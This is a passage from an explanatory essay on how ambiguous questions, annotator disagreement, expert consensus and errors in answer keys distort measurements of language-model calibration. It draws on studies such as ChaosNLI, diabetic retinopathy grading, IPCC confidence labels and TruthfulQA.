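Goloburda and colleagues compared the measures by discarding the least certain answers first and recording how much the quality of the rest improved. On their scale, 1 is the best possible order for discarding answers and 0 is a random order. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on clear questions with one answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 on a mixture of clear and underspecified questions. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42, with large differences between models.

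If a model always assumes that "the ten-dollar bill" means the US one, it names the same person in all ten replies, so its confidence measured by agreement is 100%, when it should be about 79%. Almost all of the 21-point difference is the chance that the user meant another country's bill. Repeated answers reveal that chance only if the model sometimes interprets the question differently.

The finding depends partly on a strict marking rule. A judge model counted a request for clarification as correct and any direct answer to an underspecified question as wrong, even one based on the most likely meaning. This rule would be too harsh for the ten-dollar bill example, but it is fairer for these questions because the annotators checked that they lacked the detail needed to answer them. The study also left out reasoning models, which might detect missing detail more often.

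Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tried to train models so that their confidence reflects ambiguity. They compared a model's internal activity on ambiguous sentences with its activity on clarified versions, and extracted patterns that distinguished the two. They then fine-tuned models while penalising changes to internal activity outside those patterns. Calibration improved greatly and accuracy barely changed, but the gain came mainly from reducing overconfidence. Two of the three test sets were MMLU and TruthfulQA, whose keys give one answer per question, so better scores there don't show that confidence falls when a question is unclear. The patterns could also produce false alarms. When they strengthened one, a model called a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year slightly ambiguous,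 because several people have held the title.

### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to drop questions without a single correct answer. For purely subjective questions, there is no good alternative if the score is meant to measure correctness. Other questions, such as underspecified ones, are harder to identify. Huang and colleagues used a language model to look for underspecified questions in four popular benchmarks. The share it flagged ranged from 16% in TriviaQA to 53% in FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. But the model agreed with expert labels on only 77% of a test set. If it wrongly flags one in seven clear questions, those errors would account for most of the 16% flagged in TriviaQA.

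Some flagged questions look more like errors in the answer key. One asks who wrote the "Wedding March", also known as "Here Comes the Bride". The answer key lists Mendelssohn, and the model answered Wagner. These are actually two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner.

Dropping ambiguous questions also makes the test less like real use. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty predicts errors better on unambiguous questions, so a score based only on such questions would be too favourable for a model whose users often ask ambiguous ones.

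Accepting a set of answers is the best remedy when several are correct, provided the set is complete and the confidence covers all of it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give several answers at once, with a confidence for each. On medical cases with several possible diagnoses, rewarding both correctness and calibration produced much better calibrated lists than rewarding correctness alone. "Correct" has a weaker meaning here than in the fire triangle example, because a differential diagnosis lists conditions a doctor should consider, and the patient may have only one of them.

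A set of accepted answers works badly for underspecified questions. If a question asks whose portrait is on the ten-dollar bill and the key accepts the answer for any country, a model can be 99% confident and look well calibrated while a fifth of the people asking get the wrong answer. This may be why Yang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's ambiguity did little harm. With Llama 3 8B, moving from single-answer to multiple-answer questions lowered the AUROC of the highest token probability from 0.82 to 0.70 on factual questions in MAQA, but only from 0.79 to 0.77 on AmbigQA, where the model usually settled on one reading and the key listed answers for several. Accepting both answers to a contested yes/no question is worse still, because the model can't be wrong and gets the best Brier score by stating 100% confidence on a matter that historians dispute.

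Scoring a distribution makes sense when there is a real population to match, such as annotators who disagree. For an underspecified question, the relevant population is the people who might ask it, and the distribution is the share of them who intend each reading. Evaluators rarely know these shares. Nahum and colleagues have a language model list the possible readings and estimate how likely each is. Their best method separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones with an average AUROC of 0.63, so the estimates are too weak to serve as a reference.

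For underspecified questions, it is usually better to settle on one interpretation. Huang and colleagues had one model rewrite the flagged questions and another answer them. GPT-4o's F1 score on questions from real searches rose from 37% to 57%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on TriviaQA fell slightly. These gains are an upper limit because the rewriting model could see the reference answer and might have added hints. The researchers checked for shared words, but that check would miss a hint phrased differently.

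Rewriting a question to fit its answer key can also hide an error in the key. In the question that gives the paper its title, the key's answer is Manchester City and GPT-4o's was Leicester City. The Championship is English football's second division, and Manchester City plays in the first. Rewriting the question to make Manchester City correct therefore means replacing a plausible reading with a different one. Whoever rewrites the question should either know what it was meant to ask or choose a meaning without looking at the key.

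In everyday use, nobody rewrites unclear questions to make them clearer before the model sees them, so a good assistant sometimes has to ask what the user means. If evaluators give credit for asking, however, a model could earn full marks on unclear questions by asking every time. Goloburda and colleagues partly avoid this by mixing in clear questions, where only a correct answer earns a mark. A request for clarification isn't true or false, so it has no natural place on a reliability diagram. Evaluators could instead report how often the model asks for clarification on unclear questions and on clear ones, and calculate calibration only from the clear questions it answers.

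## Majority votes when annotators disagree

Evaluators rarely know what share of people intend each reading of an underspecified question. For many classification tasks, several annotators labelled every item, so the share who chose each label provides similar information. But benchmark makers usually keep only the label that most annotators chose.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, show how much a majority vote can discard. Five annotators rated each of a large set of Instagram comments as not bullying or as mild, moderate or severe bullying. A comment counted as bullying if at least three annotators chose any of the three bullying levels. Of the 11,310 comments that did, 1,757 had no single most common severity level, so the researchers left them out of their main comparisons. All five annotators agreed on the severity of only 4% of the remaining comments.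 For another 20%, the most common level had just two votes. A moderator who sees the label "moderate" can't tell whether all five annotators chose it or two of them thought the comment was severe.

### A task that splits 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% the other on every item of a task. A model that has learned this split picks the more popular label with 70% confidence. With enough votes per item, the majority vote always matches the more popular label, so every answer counts as correct. Accuracy is 100%, average confidence is 70% and the ECE is 0.30. The model can reach an ECE of zero only by assigning 100% confidence to labels that 30% of annotators would not choose.

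If the evaluator instead marks each answer against one randomly chosen annotator, the result reverses. The model that reports 70% has an ECE of zero, and the one that reports 100% has an ECE of 0.30. With a few votes per item, each model's ECE falls in between, because the less popular label sometimes wins by chance.

| Votes per item | Popular label wins | ECE at 70% confidence | ECE at 100% confidence |
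|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 92% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 101 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Paying for more votes therefore makes the first model look worse, even though neither the model nor the annotators' opinions have changed.

Unlike random errors in the answer key, majority voting makes this model look underconfident. When people disagree on a task, apparent underconfidence may therefore mean only that the model's probabilities reflect their disagreement.

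### One hundred votes per item

Baan and colleagues made this argument and tested it on ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset. In this task, people read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). ChaosNLI includes only items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and it adds 100 new votes for each.

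Some items were easy, such as one where all 100 annotators accepted that a man running a marathon is running. But when the text was "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement was "The woman is sewing", 35 chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction.

Baan and colleagues considered a predictor that reports the annotators' vote shares for each item as its probabilities. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its ECE on about 1,500 items was 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for the task, matched the majority on 74% of items and had an ECE of 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than the vote shares themselves.

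They then used temperature scaling to soften RoBERTa's probabilities. The ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer predictions were far from the vote shares, but fewer were very close to them. These results were close to the best that temperature scaling could do, because the researchers chose the temperature using the test items.

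To see what a good result would look like, they drew 20 of each item's 100 votes and used the shares among those 20 as predictions. These predictions came far closer to the full vote than either version of RoBERTa did. The comparison slightly favors the 20 votes, since they were also among the 100 used for scoring, but the gap was very large.

ECE against the majority label is a coherent measure if confidence means the probability that most annotators chose a given label. If the votes split 70 to 30, a perfect predictor should then report 100% for the majority label, and its ECE would be zero. Baan and colleagues instead require that a model reporting the vote shares count as perfectly calibrated, which is reasonable only if its probabilities are meant to describe those shares.

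In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) treat calibration against majority labels and predicting disagreement as separate abilities. They give the example of an item on which annotators split 60 to 40. A model that gives the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error on that item, but its confidence doesn't show that people disagreed. It is therefore risky to calibrate a model to majority labels and then use its confidence to decide which items are contested.

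### Comparing a model with the votes

The human judgement distribution is the share of a population of annotators who would choose each label for an item. Baan and colleagues propose three ways to compare a model with it. If $\pi_c$ is the share of people who choose label $c$ and $f_c$ is the model's probability for it, the distance between them is

$$\text{DistCE} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c - \pi_c|$$

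This is 0 if the model matches the votes exactly and 1 if it puts all its probability on labels that nobody chose. The entropy error, EntCE, is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. It is negative when the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the votes. The ranking score, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels as the annotators do.

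The table applies these measures to three invented predictions for an item on which people split 70% entailment, 20% neutral and 10% contradiction.

| Model's probabilities | Distance | Entropy error | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 4%, 6% | 0.20 | −0.41 | no |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.20 | +0.23 | yes |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.00 | no |

The predictions of 90% and 50% are equally far from the annotators' votes, but their entropy shows that the first is too confident and the second is not confident enough. Entropy alone would not reveal the error in the last prediction, which has the right spread but favours the wrong label.

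These measures need many votes per item. Baan and colleagues call the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares a proper scoring rule, but it favors the true probabilities only if the vote shares are accurate. With one vote per item and a true split of 70 to 30, a model that reports 70% for the majority answer has an expected distance of 0.42, while one that reports 100% has a better score of 0.30. With five votes, reporting 80% still scores slightly better than reporting 70%. Squared differences, as in the Brier score, avoid this problem, so they are the safer choice for data sets with three or five annotators.

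In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep ECE but mark each answer against randomly drawn votes. Their small artificial data set mixed clear-cut items with items whose votes split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling with majority labels cut the ordinary ECE from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against random votes from 0.063 to 0.096, because it made the model more confident.

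Fitting the temperature to a single random vote per item, rather than to the majority label, can reduce calibration error with little extra work. When Tao and colleagues did this for a larger version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, its ECE against random votes was 0.028, compared with 0.106 with majority labels.

A model that always reports the average vote share gets an ECE of zero against random votes, so a low ECE doesn't show that a model recognises which items are contested. Checking individual items takes more votes. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on different numbers of ChaosNLI votes. About ten votes per item gave most of the possible improvement in matching the vote shares, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50.

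Kohli also found that the choice of reference changes which training method appears better calibrated. A classifier trained on majority labels and one trained on vote shares were about equally accurate. The one trained on majority labels had the lower ECE when measured against the majority label (0.036 compared with 0.098) but the higher ECE when measured against the vote shares (0.090 compared with 0.031).

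### Tests on recent models

Newer models often predict the majority label well without matching how annotators' votes were split. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters that can read text and images. They took 225 inference items based on photo captions and made a second version of each, replacing the caption with the photo. The same five annotators judged both versions.

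With text, the best models matched the majority on 91% of items. Their average distance from the votes was just under 0.20, and the worst model's was 0.34. With photos, the distances ranged from 0.39 to 0.56. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to the annotators' disagreement and self-reported doubts.

Some of that distance is sampling noise. On items that split 70 to 30, even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would differ from the shares in five votes by 0.17 on average. The noise is lower here because the annotators were unanimous on nearly half the text items, but it probably accounts for a noticeable part of the best scores.

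In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of 28 labels best described the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments. They collected 40 replies per comment from each model and compared each label's share of the replies with its share of the human votes. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. It was 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Temperature scaling lowered GPT-5.4-mini's divergence only to 0.55.

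These scores look worse than they would on typical comments. Each comment had only three to five annotators, and the researchers deliberately included many on which no two annotators agreed. But a small model trained on the same kind of data scored 0.30 on the same comments, so noise can't explain the whole gap.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI and found that reasoning before answering usually moved the models' probabilities only somewhat closer to the annotators' votes. To find out why, they gave each model reasoning written by other models. On one part of ChaosNLI, the text largely determined the top answer, while the rest of the distribution depended mainly on the model reading it. The text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, and the model explained 83% of the variation in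 divergence from the votes.

Ni and colleagues asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of annotators would choose a label, using data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On the items annotators disagreed about most, asking directly worked better than counting a model's repeated answers in 98% of comparisons. On the same items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons.

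The contested items were those where between a third and a half of the annotators chose the less popular label, so always answering 50% would never be more than 17 points off. Averaged over model sizes, the language models were off by 19 to 29 points in every set-up. The constant answer has an unfair advantage because it relies on knowing how the researchers chose the items, but the models were still poor at recognising an even split.

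### Votes as the target and votes as evidence

Whether a model should match the votes depends on what the label is meant to record. If an editor wants to know how many readers will take a remark as an insult, the share who do is the answer. Votes are only evidence when the question is about something other than the readers. If 70 of 100 annotators say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that gives Sydney 70% matches their votes exactly but favors a wrong answer, since the capital is Canberra.

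For the loom item, the model should give entailment a probability of 35% if the aim is to predict how people understand the sentence. If the aim is to find out whether the woman is sewing, the fact that looms are for weaving matters more than the vote. Some of the 35 annotators may use "sewing" loosely, and others may not know what a loom does.

Even when votes are the target, some are mistakes. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes VariErr, which checked 500 ChaosNLI items in two rounds to separate errors from real differences of interpretation. Real differences can be common. In the hate-speech data studied in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators marked the words that had influenced them. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 73% had marked substantially overlapping words.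 These pairs seem to have noticed the same things but disagreed about whether they made the post hateful.

Disagreement also doesn't mean that each annotator was unsure. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their confidence still averaged 4.7 on text items that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones.

A vote share also depends on who the annotators are. *Threading the Needle* (2025) compared 15 items that appear in four data sets with different annotators, and found identical shares in only 2.2% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the groups differed, because small samples from the same population also rarely give identical shares. But groups can differ, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one population's uncertainty isn't universally correct. Bisharat and colleagues found that a model trained to predict vote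 shares on irony matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels. It didn't narrow the gap between the groups, because it gives only one prediction per text.

Once the evaluator has chosen a population, more votes settle how that population would answer. If the true share is $\pi$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ random votes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}}$$

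For a share of 70%, this is about 20 percentage points with five votes, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000.

Adding annotators makes a majority vote more reliable only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are largely independent. Suppose annotators are asked for the capital of Australia, and each has a 30% chance of knowing it is Canberra and otherwise says Sydney. A majority vote among five annotators is then right 16% of the time, and a vote among 101 is almost never right. The extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how many people believe the capital is Sydney. An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone whether the majority is right, because a 70 to 30 split looks the same either way. The evaluator needs other information, such as each annotator's error rate, a specialist's judgement or an atlas.

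## Expert consensus as the standard

When votes from ordinary annotators can't show whether the majority is right, evaluators usually turn to specialists. In the simplest arrangement, used in ConfidenceBench and the original Humanity's Last Exam, one specialist writes each question and its answer, and reviewers check them. This is cheap, but it doesn't show how many other specialists would give the same answer.

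Several specialists can instead label each item independently and let the majority decide. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes two other ways to settle disagreements in medical imaging. Another grader, usually more senior, can arbitrate, or the specialists can discuss every disagreement until they all agree, which is called adjudication.

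For broader questions, evaluators often take the answer from a published assessment in which many experts have weighed the evidence. Examples are clinical guidelines, systematic reviews of medical trials and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### What discussion changes

Krause and colleagues at Google studied photographs of the retina from people screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs on a five-point scale from no disease to the most advanced form, then discussed those they disagreed on.

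Discussion changed the majority grade of 113 photographs, about 6%, and made it more severe in 97 of them. The majority had missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease, or 12%. Working alone, each specialist had missed between 18% and 26%. (These figures probably flatter the specialists, because they helped to set the final grades.)

Suppose a perfect system gives all 210 of these cases a 100% probability of moderate or worse disease and every other photograph 0%. Only 88% of its positive answers match the majority grades, so it looks overconfident by 12 points on the patients who matter most. Its ECE is still only 0.02 because most of the photographs show healthy eyes.

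Krause and colleagues measured how the choice of label changed AUROC, but they didn't report calibration. The table shows how well three versions of their system detected moderate or worse disease.

| Reference label | Earlier system | Earlier system with sharper images | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

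The majority labels made the two weaker versions look better than they were. Sharper images account for about three quarters of the total gain under the majority labels, but less than half under the adjudicated ones.

The choice of label mattered even more for detecting mild disease or worse. Sharper images improved AUROC by less than a point when measured against the majority grades, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated ones. This is probably because the sign of mild disease is often a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is easy to miss. Of the 125 photographs that the specialists finally graded as mild, the majority had first called 58 healthy. The majority grades therefore penalized a system for correctly detecting bulges that most of the specialists had missed.

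Some discussions corrected plain mistakes, such as taking a speck of dust on the lens for a microaneurysm. In others, the specialists agreed on more precise definitions of severity, because the official ones left unclear whether a photograph with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Another panel might have chosen different definitions.

The researchers used two definitions of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. In the images for developing the system, fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre were a reason to refer the patient, but in the test images the limit was one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) The same photograph could therefore get opposite labels under the two definitions, even if all the specialists agreed each time.

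Agreement also can't supply information that the photographs lack. Diagnosing macular oedema properly generally requires stereoscopic images or a scan of the retina's layers, so three specialists could agree about every deposit and still be wrong about the swelling.

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warned in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that members write down their own assessments before the discussion starts, as the retina specialists did by first grading alone. Publishing those first grades with the final ones lets others see which labels the specialists agreed on from the start and which they settled through discussion.

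### Experts' confidence as the label

The IPCC attaches a level of confidence to many of its findings, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 such statements from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each labelled low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels from 300 statements and asked language models which level the scientists had chosen. This test set had 50 low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high confidence statements.

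GPT-4 chose the right level for 44.3% of the statements, or 47.0% when the prompt included four solved examples. Three volunteers without scientific training averaged 36.2%. Always answering "high" would have scored 33%, slightly more than Cohere's Command-XL, which scored 31% to 32%.

To see the direction of the errors, Lacombe and colleagues converted the levels to numbers from 0 to 3. The table shows the average rating for the statements at each level. Both models were given the solved examples.

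| | Low (0) | Medium (1) | High (2) | Very high (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Command-XL | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.55 |
| Volunteers | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 1.88 |
| Random guessing | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The models were overconfident about statements with low and medium confidence, as the researchers emphasise, but GPT-4 also rated the "very high" statements a full level too low. A model that can't tell the levels apart will make both errors, since a wrong guess about a "low" statement can only be too high and a wrong guess about a "very high" one can only be too low. Averaged over all 300 statements, GPT-4's ratings were only 0.1 too high. Command-XL did tend to overrate, by an average of 0.7.

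Two years later, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with models that reason before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7%, barely more than GPT-4 had. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 53.7% after training on the remaining statements.

They also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason. It scored 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. As the budget grew from zero to 384 tokens, its average rating rose from 6% above the experts' average to 21% above. A second task was to predict how an international agency had classified the evidence that various substances cause cancer. Reasoning lowered accuracy on that task from 66.9% to 62.4%.

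These results don't support the idea that longer reasoning helps with this task, and they are only weak evidence that it hurts. They come from one model, and with 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of more than five points. The accuracy gain from a short reasoning budget is ten statements.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web raised its score to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are free online and print each label directly after its statement, so the model may have looked up the labels.

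### Matching the experts and being right

The models in both studies predicted scientists' confidence, so "overconfidence" here means overestimating how confident the scientists were. The models were never asked how confident they were in their own predictions. If GPT-4 had stated 47% confidence in each label it chose, it would have been perfectly calibrated to the IPCC's labels while getting most of them wrong.

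The labels also don't show how often the statements are true. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* describes an earlier scale, on which high confidence meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and low confidence about 2 in 10. Mastrandrea and colleagues replaced that scale for later reports and wrote that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". (A separate scale covers probability, on which "likely" means at least 66%.) For example, the sixth assessment reports low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones, which means that the evidence is poor, not that any particular trend is probably false.

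Some experts do give probabilities. If $E$ is the experts' confidence in a statement, $C$ the model's, and $Y$ is 1 when the statement is true, a model that copies the experts exactly has $C = E$, so

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p) = P(Y=1 \mid E=p)$$

A model whose confidence always matches that of experts is exactly as well calibrated as they are. If the statements that experts call 90% certain are true 75% of the time, the model is overconfident by 15 points on those statements.

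Medical evidence gives some idea of how large this problem can be. Reviewers often grade the strength of evidence for a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or insufficient. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested whether these grades predict what later studies find. They used 37 Cochrane reports, which are systematic reviews of medical research, to reconstruct the evidence available at earlier dates. Professional reviewers graded the resulting 160 partial collections of evidence, and the researchers checked whether each estimate stayed stable as further studies came in. The researchers used stability as a proxy for truth because they thought the true effect of a treatment can rarely be known.

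In an earlier survey, experts expected at least 86% of estimates graded "high" to remain stable, but between 71% and 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected at most 33% of estimates graded "insufficient" to remain stable, but 54% did even on the strictest definition. A model that copied the grades and assigned them the probabilities these experts expected would have been overconfident about estimates with strong evidence and underconfident about those with weak evidence.

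Only 17 collections had a high grade, so the first result is based on 12 or 13 stable estimates and could be partly due to chance. The second result may not apply to weak evidence in general, because Gartlehner and colleagues used only reports whose evidence eventually received a high grade, and early findings on such questions may hold up unusually well.

### How often consensus changes

Estimates of how often accepted medical views are overturned vary widely. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 medical reversals in 3,017 trials, or 13%. A medical reversal is an established practice that a trial finds no better than an older or lesser treatment. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed. Among the other 1,644, which tested established practices, the rate was 24%.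 *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar study of cancer journals, found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

Guidelines look more durable. Mark Neuman and colleagues followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American cardiology guidelines to the next edition. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the next edition kept 80.0% of them, weakened 8.9% and dropped 10.8%. It reversed only 0.3%, or about two recommendations. The American College of Cardiology's *Durability of Class I ACC AHA Clinical Practice Guideline* (2014) reports that 90.5% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials were kept, compared with 73.7% of those based on opinion.

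The rate is higher still for systematic reviews. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 1,535 medical questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them, or a third. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a clear answer. In those cases, the earlier verdict may have been right given the evidence at the time.

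These percentages don't measure the share of false labels in an answer key. Researchers are more likely to test a practice in a trial if someone doubts it, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices may have affected their sample. The newer finding can also be wrong. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the reversals in their sample, and most of the others had inconclusive reviews or none. Many medical exam questions also cover subjects such as anatomy, which no trial of a treatment would overturn.

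Even for an answer key made entirely of cardiology recommendations, the most that false labels could shift a model's ECE ranges from 0.003, if only the outright reversals were false, to 0.20, if every recommendation that didn't survive was false. The comparison by type of evidence is more useful, because an evaluator can use it to decide which labels to check first.

An outdated answer key can also change which model looks better. Vladika and colleagues scored eight models on the 512 questions against both the outdated and the latest verdicts. GPT-4o scored 34.1 out of 100 with the old verdicts and 31.1 with the new ones, while Llama 3.3 70B went from 26.7 to 34.1. All these scores are close to what guessing among three verdicts would produce, so they are weak evidence of either model's medical knowledge.

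Adding a date to each question solves part of the problem. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) define the correct answer as the advice in a guideline from a stated year. They wrote 721 questions about advice that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%, so an evaluator who used undated questions and an outdated answer key could have mistaken a fairly accurate model for a very poor one. The advice in a 2018 guideline will never change, but calibration on dated questions shows only that a model's confidence matches its accuracy in recalling guidelines, not its accuracy about whether treatments work.

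### When consensus deserves trust

On most technical questions, expert consensus is the most reliable standard available at the time of evaluation. Specialists can check a calculation, notice a flaw in a study and explain their reasons to each other, which a count of lay votes can't capture. Later events may settle a forecast, but they won't settle a diagnosis based on an old photograph. When a model contradicts a well-supported consensus, the model is usually wrong. The record in cardiology fits this view, since outright reversals of consensus were very rare.

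Expert consensus is weakest as a standard when it rests on opinion, when the field has changed since the experts met, or when the experts all relied on the same limited evidence. Adding more experts who rely on that same evidence helps little, just as adding more annotators doesn't help when they share a misconception.

Consensus is also a poor standard for a model that is more accurate than the experts. Suppose the experts are right on 90% of a set of difficult questions, and the model is right on 97%, with 97% confidence in each answer. The two can agree on at most the 90% of questions the experts get right, plus the 3% the model gets wrong, if the experts give the same wrong answers. Measured against the consensus, the model's accuracy is therefore at most 93%, and this perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by at least four percentage points.

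An evaluator who suspects this can have specialists re-examine the questions where the model confidently disagreed with the consensus, without telling them which answer came from the model. The evaluator can also report calibration separately for the questions on which the experts agreed before discussion. If the model looks overconfident only on the remaining questions, the labels may be wrong, although those questions are probably harder for the model too.

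## How a model can agree with the key and be wrong about the world

When a model gives the same false answer as the answer key, the answer counts as correct, without the confident disagreement that would give an evaluator a reason to recheck the question. These shared errors make the model seem more accurate than it is. They can arise whenever the people who write answer keys believe the same false things that appear in the text models learn from.

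### How one mistake reaches both the model and the key

The letters SOS originally stood for nothing; their pattern in Morse code is simply easy to recognise. Many people would say they stood for "Save Our Ship", and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave that answer when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested it in *TruthfulQA*.

Pretraining encourages this. For each token, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose 90% of the passages that explain SOS say "Save Our Ship". If the model gives that answer a probability of $p$, its average loss is

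$$-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The formula doesn't include what the letters really stood for.

Suppose a quiz writer relies on memory or a website. If quiz writers choose answers in the same proportions as other authors do, the key will list "Save Our Ship" with a probability of 90%, which equals the model's confidence. If this held for every question, the model would be perfectly calibrated to the key, whatever the facts were. The quiz writers would have unintentionally made text frequency the reference, as Tomov and colleagues did deliberately for questions with several answers.

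Real keys are better than that because their writers usually check the answers, though mostly against other text. A mistake common enough to pass that check probably also appears many times in the model's training data.

### Perfect calibration at 85% accuracy

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 850 of them are true. Of the 150 false answers, 50 match false answers in the key, and the key is right everywhere else. The model gets 850 + 50 = 900 marks. Its apparent accuracy is 90%, its apparent ECE is zero, and its point on the reliability diagram lies exactly on the diagonal. Its true accuracy is 85%, so it is overconfident by five points. (In the four-case table, $s$ is 5% and $r$ is zero.)

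A second model gives the same answers with the same confidence, except that it gets those 50 questions right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the key makes it look overconfident.

| | Repeats the key's 50 errors | Gives the true answer to those 50 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Apparent accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Brier score with true labels | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| Brier score with the key | 0.090 | 0.130 |

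An evaluator with only the key would choose the wrong model by every measure in the table that they could calculate.

As with other key errors, testing the first model on more questions from the same source wouldn't help. The 95% margin of error on its apparent accuracy is about 1.9 points with 1,000 questions and about 0.2 points with 100,000, but the estimate is centred on 90% in both cases. Splitting the test in half would also give 90% in each half. A second benchmark would help only if its answers came from a different source, and benchmark makers often copy answers from older tests.

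Little direct evidence shows how common shared errors are. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a researcher checked the keys of 100 TriviaQA questions by hand. Three keys were false, and the model had been marked wrong on all three, so the check found no shared errors. That is mildly reassuring, but a check this small could easily miss them. In the worked example, one in 18 answers marked correct is a shared error, and a sample of 25 answers marked correct would contain no shared errors about a quarter of the time. The researcher also judged each key by finding an online source, so the check would have missed a mistake that most online sources repeat.

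### What TruthfulQA found in 2021

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to study imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely under the distribution of text the model learned from. One example is the claim that SOS stands for "Save Our Ship". GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 is false but not imitative, because people don't commonly write that. The researchers expected larger models to make fewer mistakes like the arithmetic one and more imitative ones, since larger models reproduce their training text more closely.

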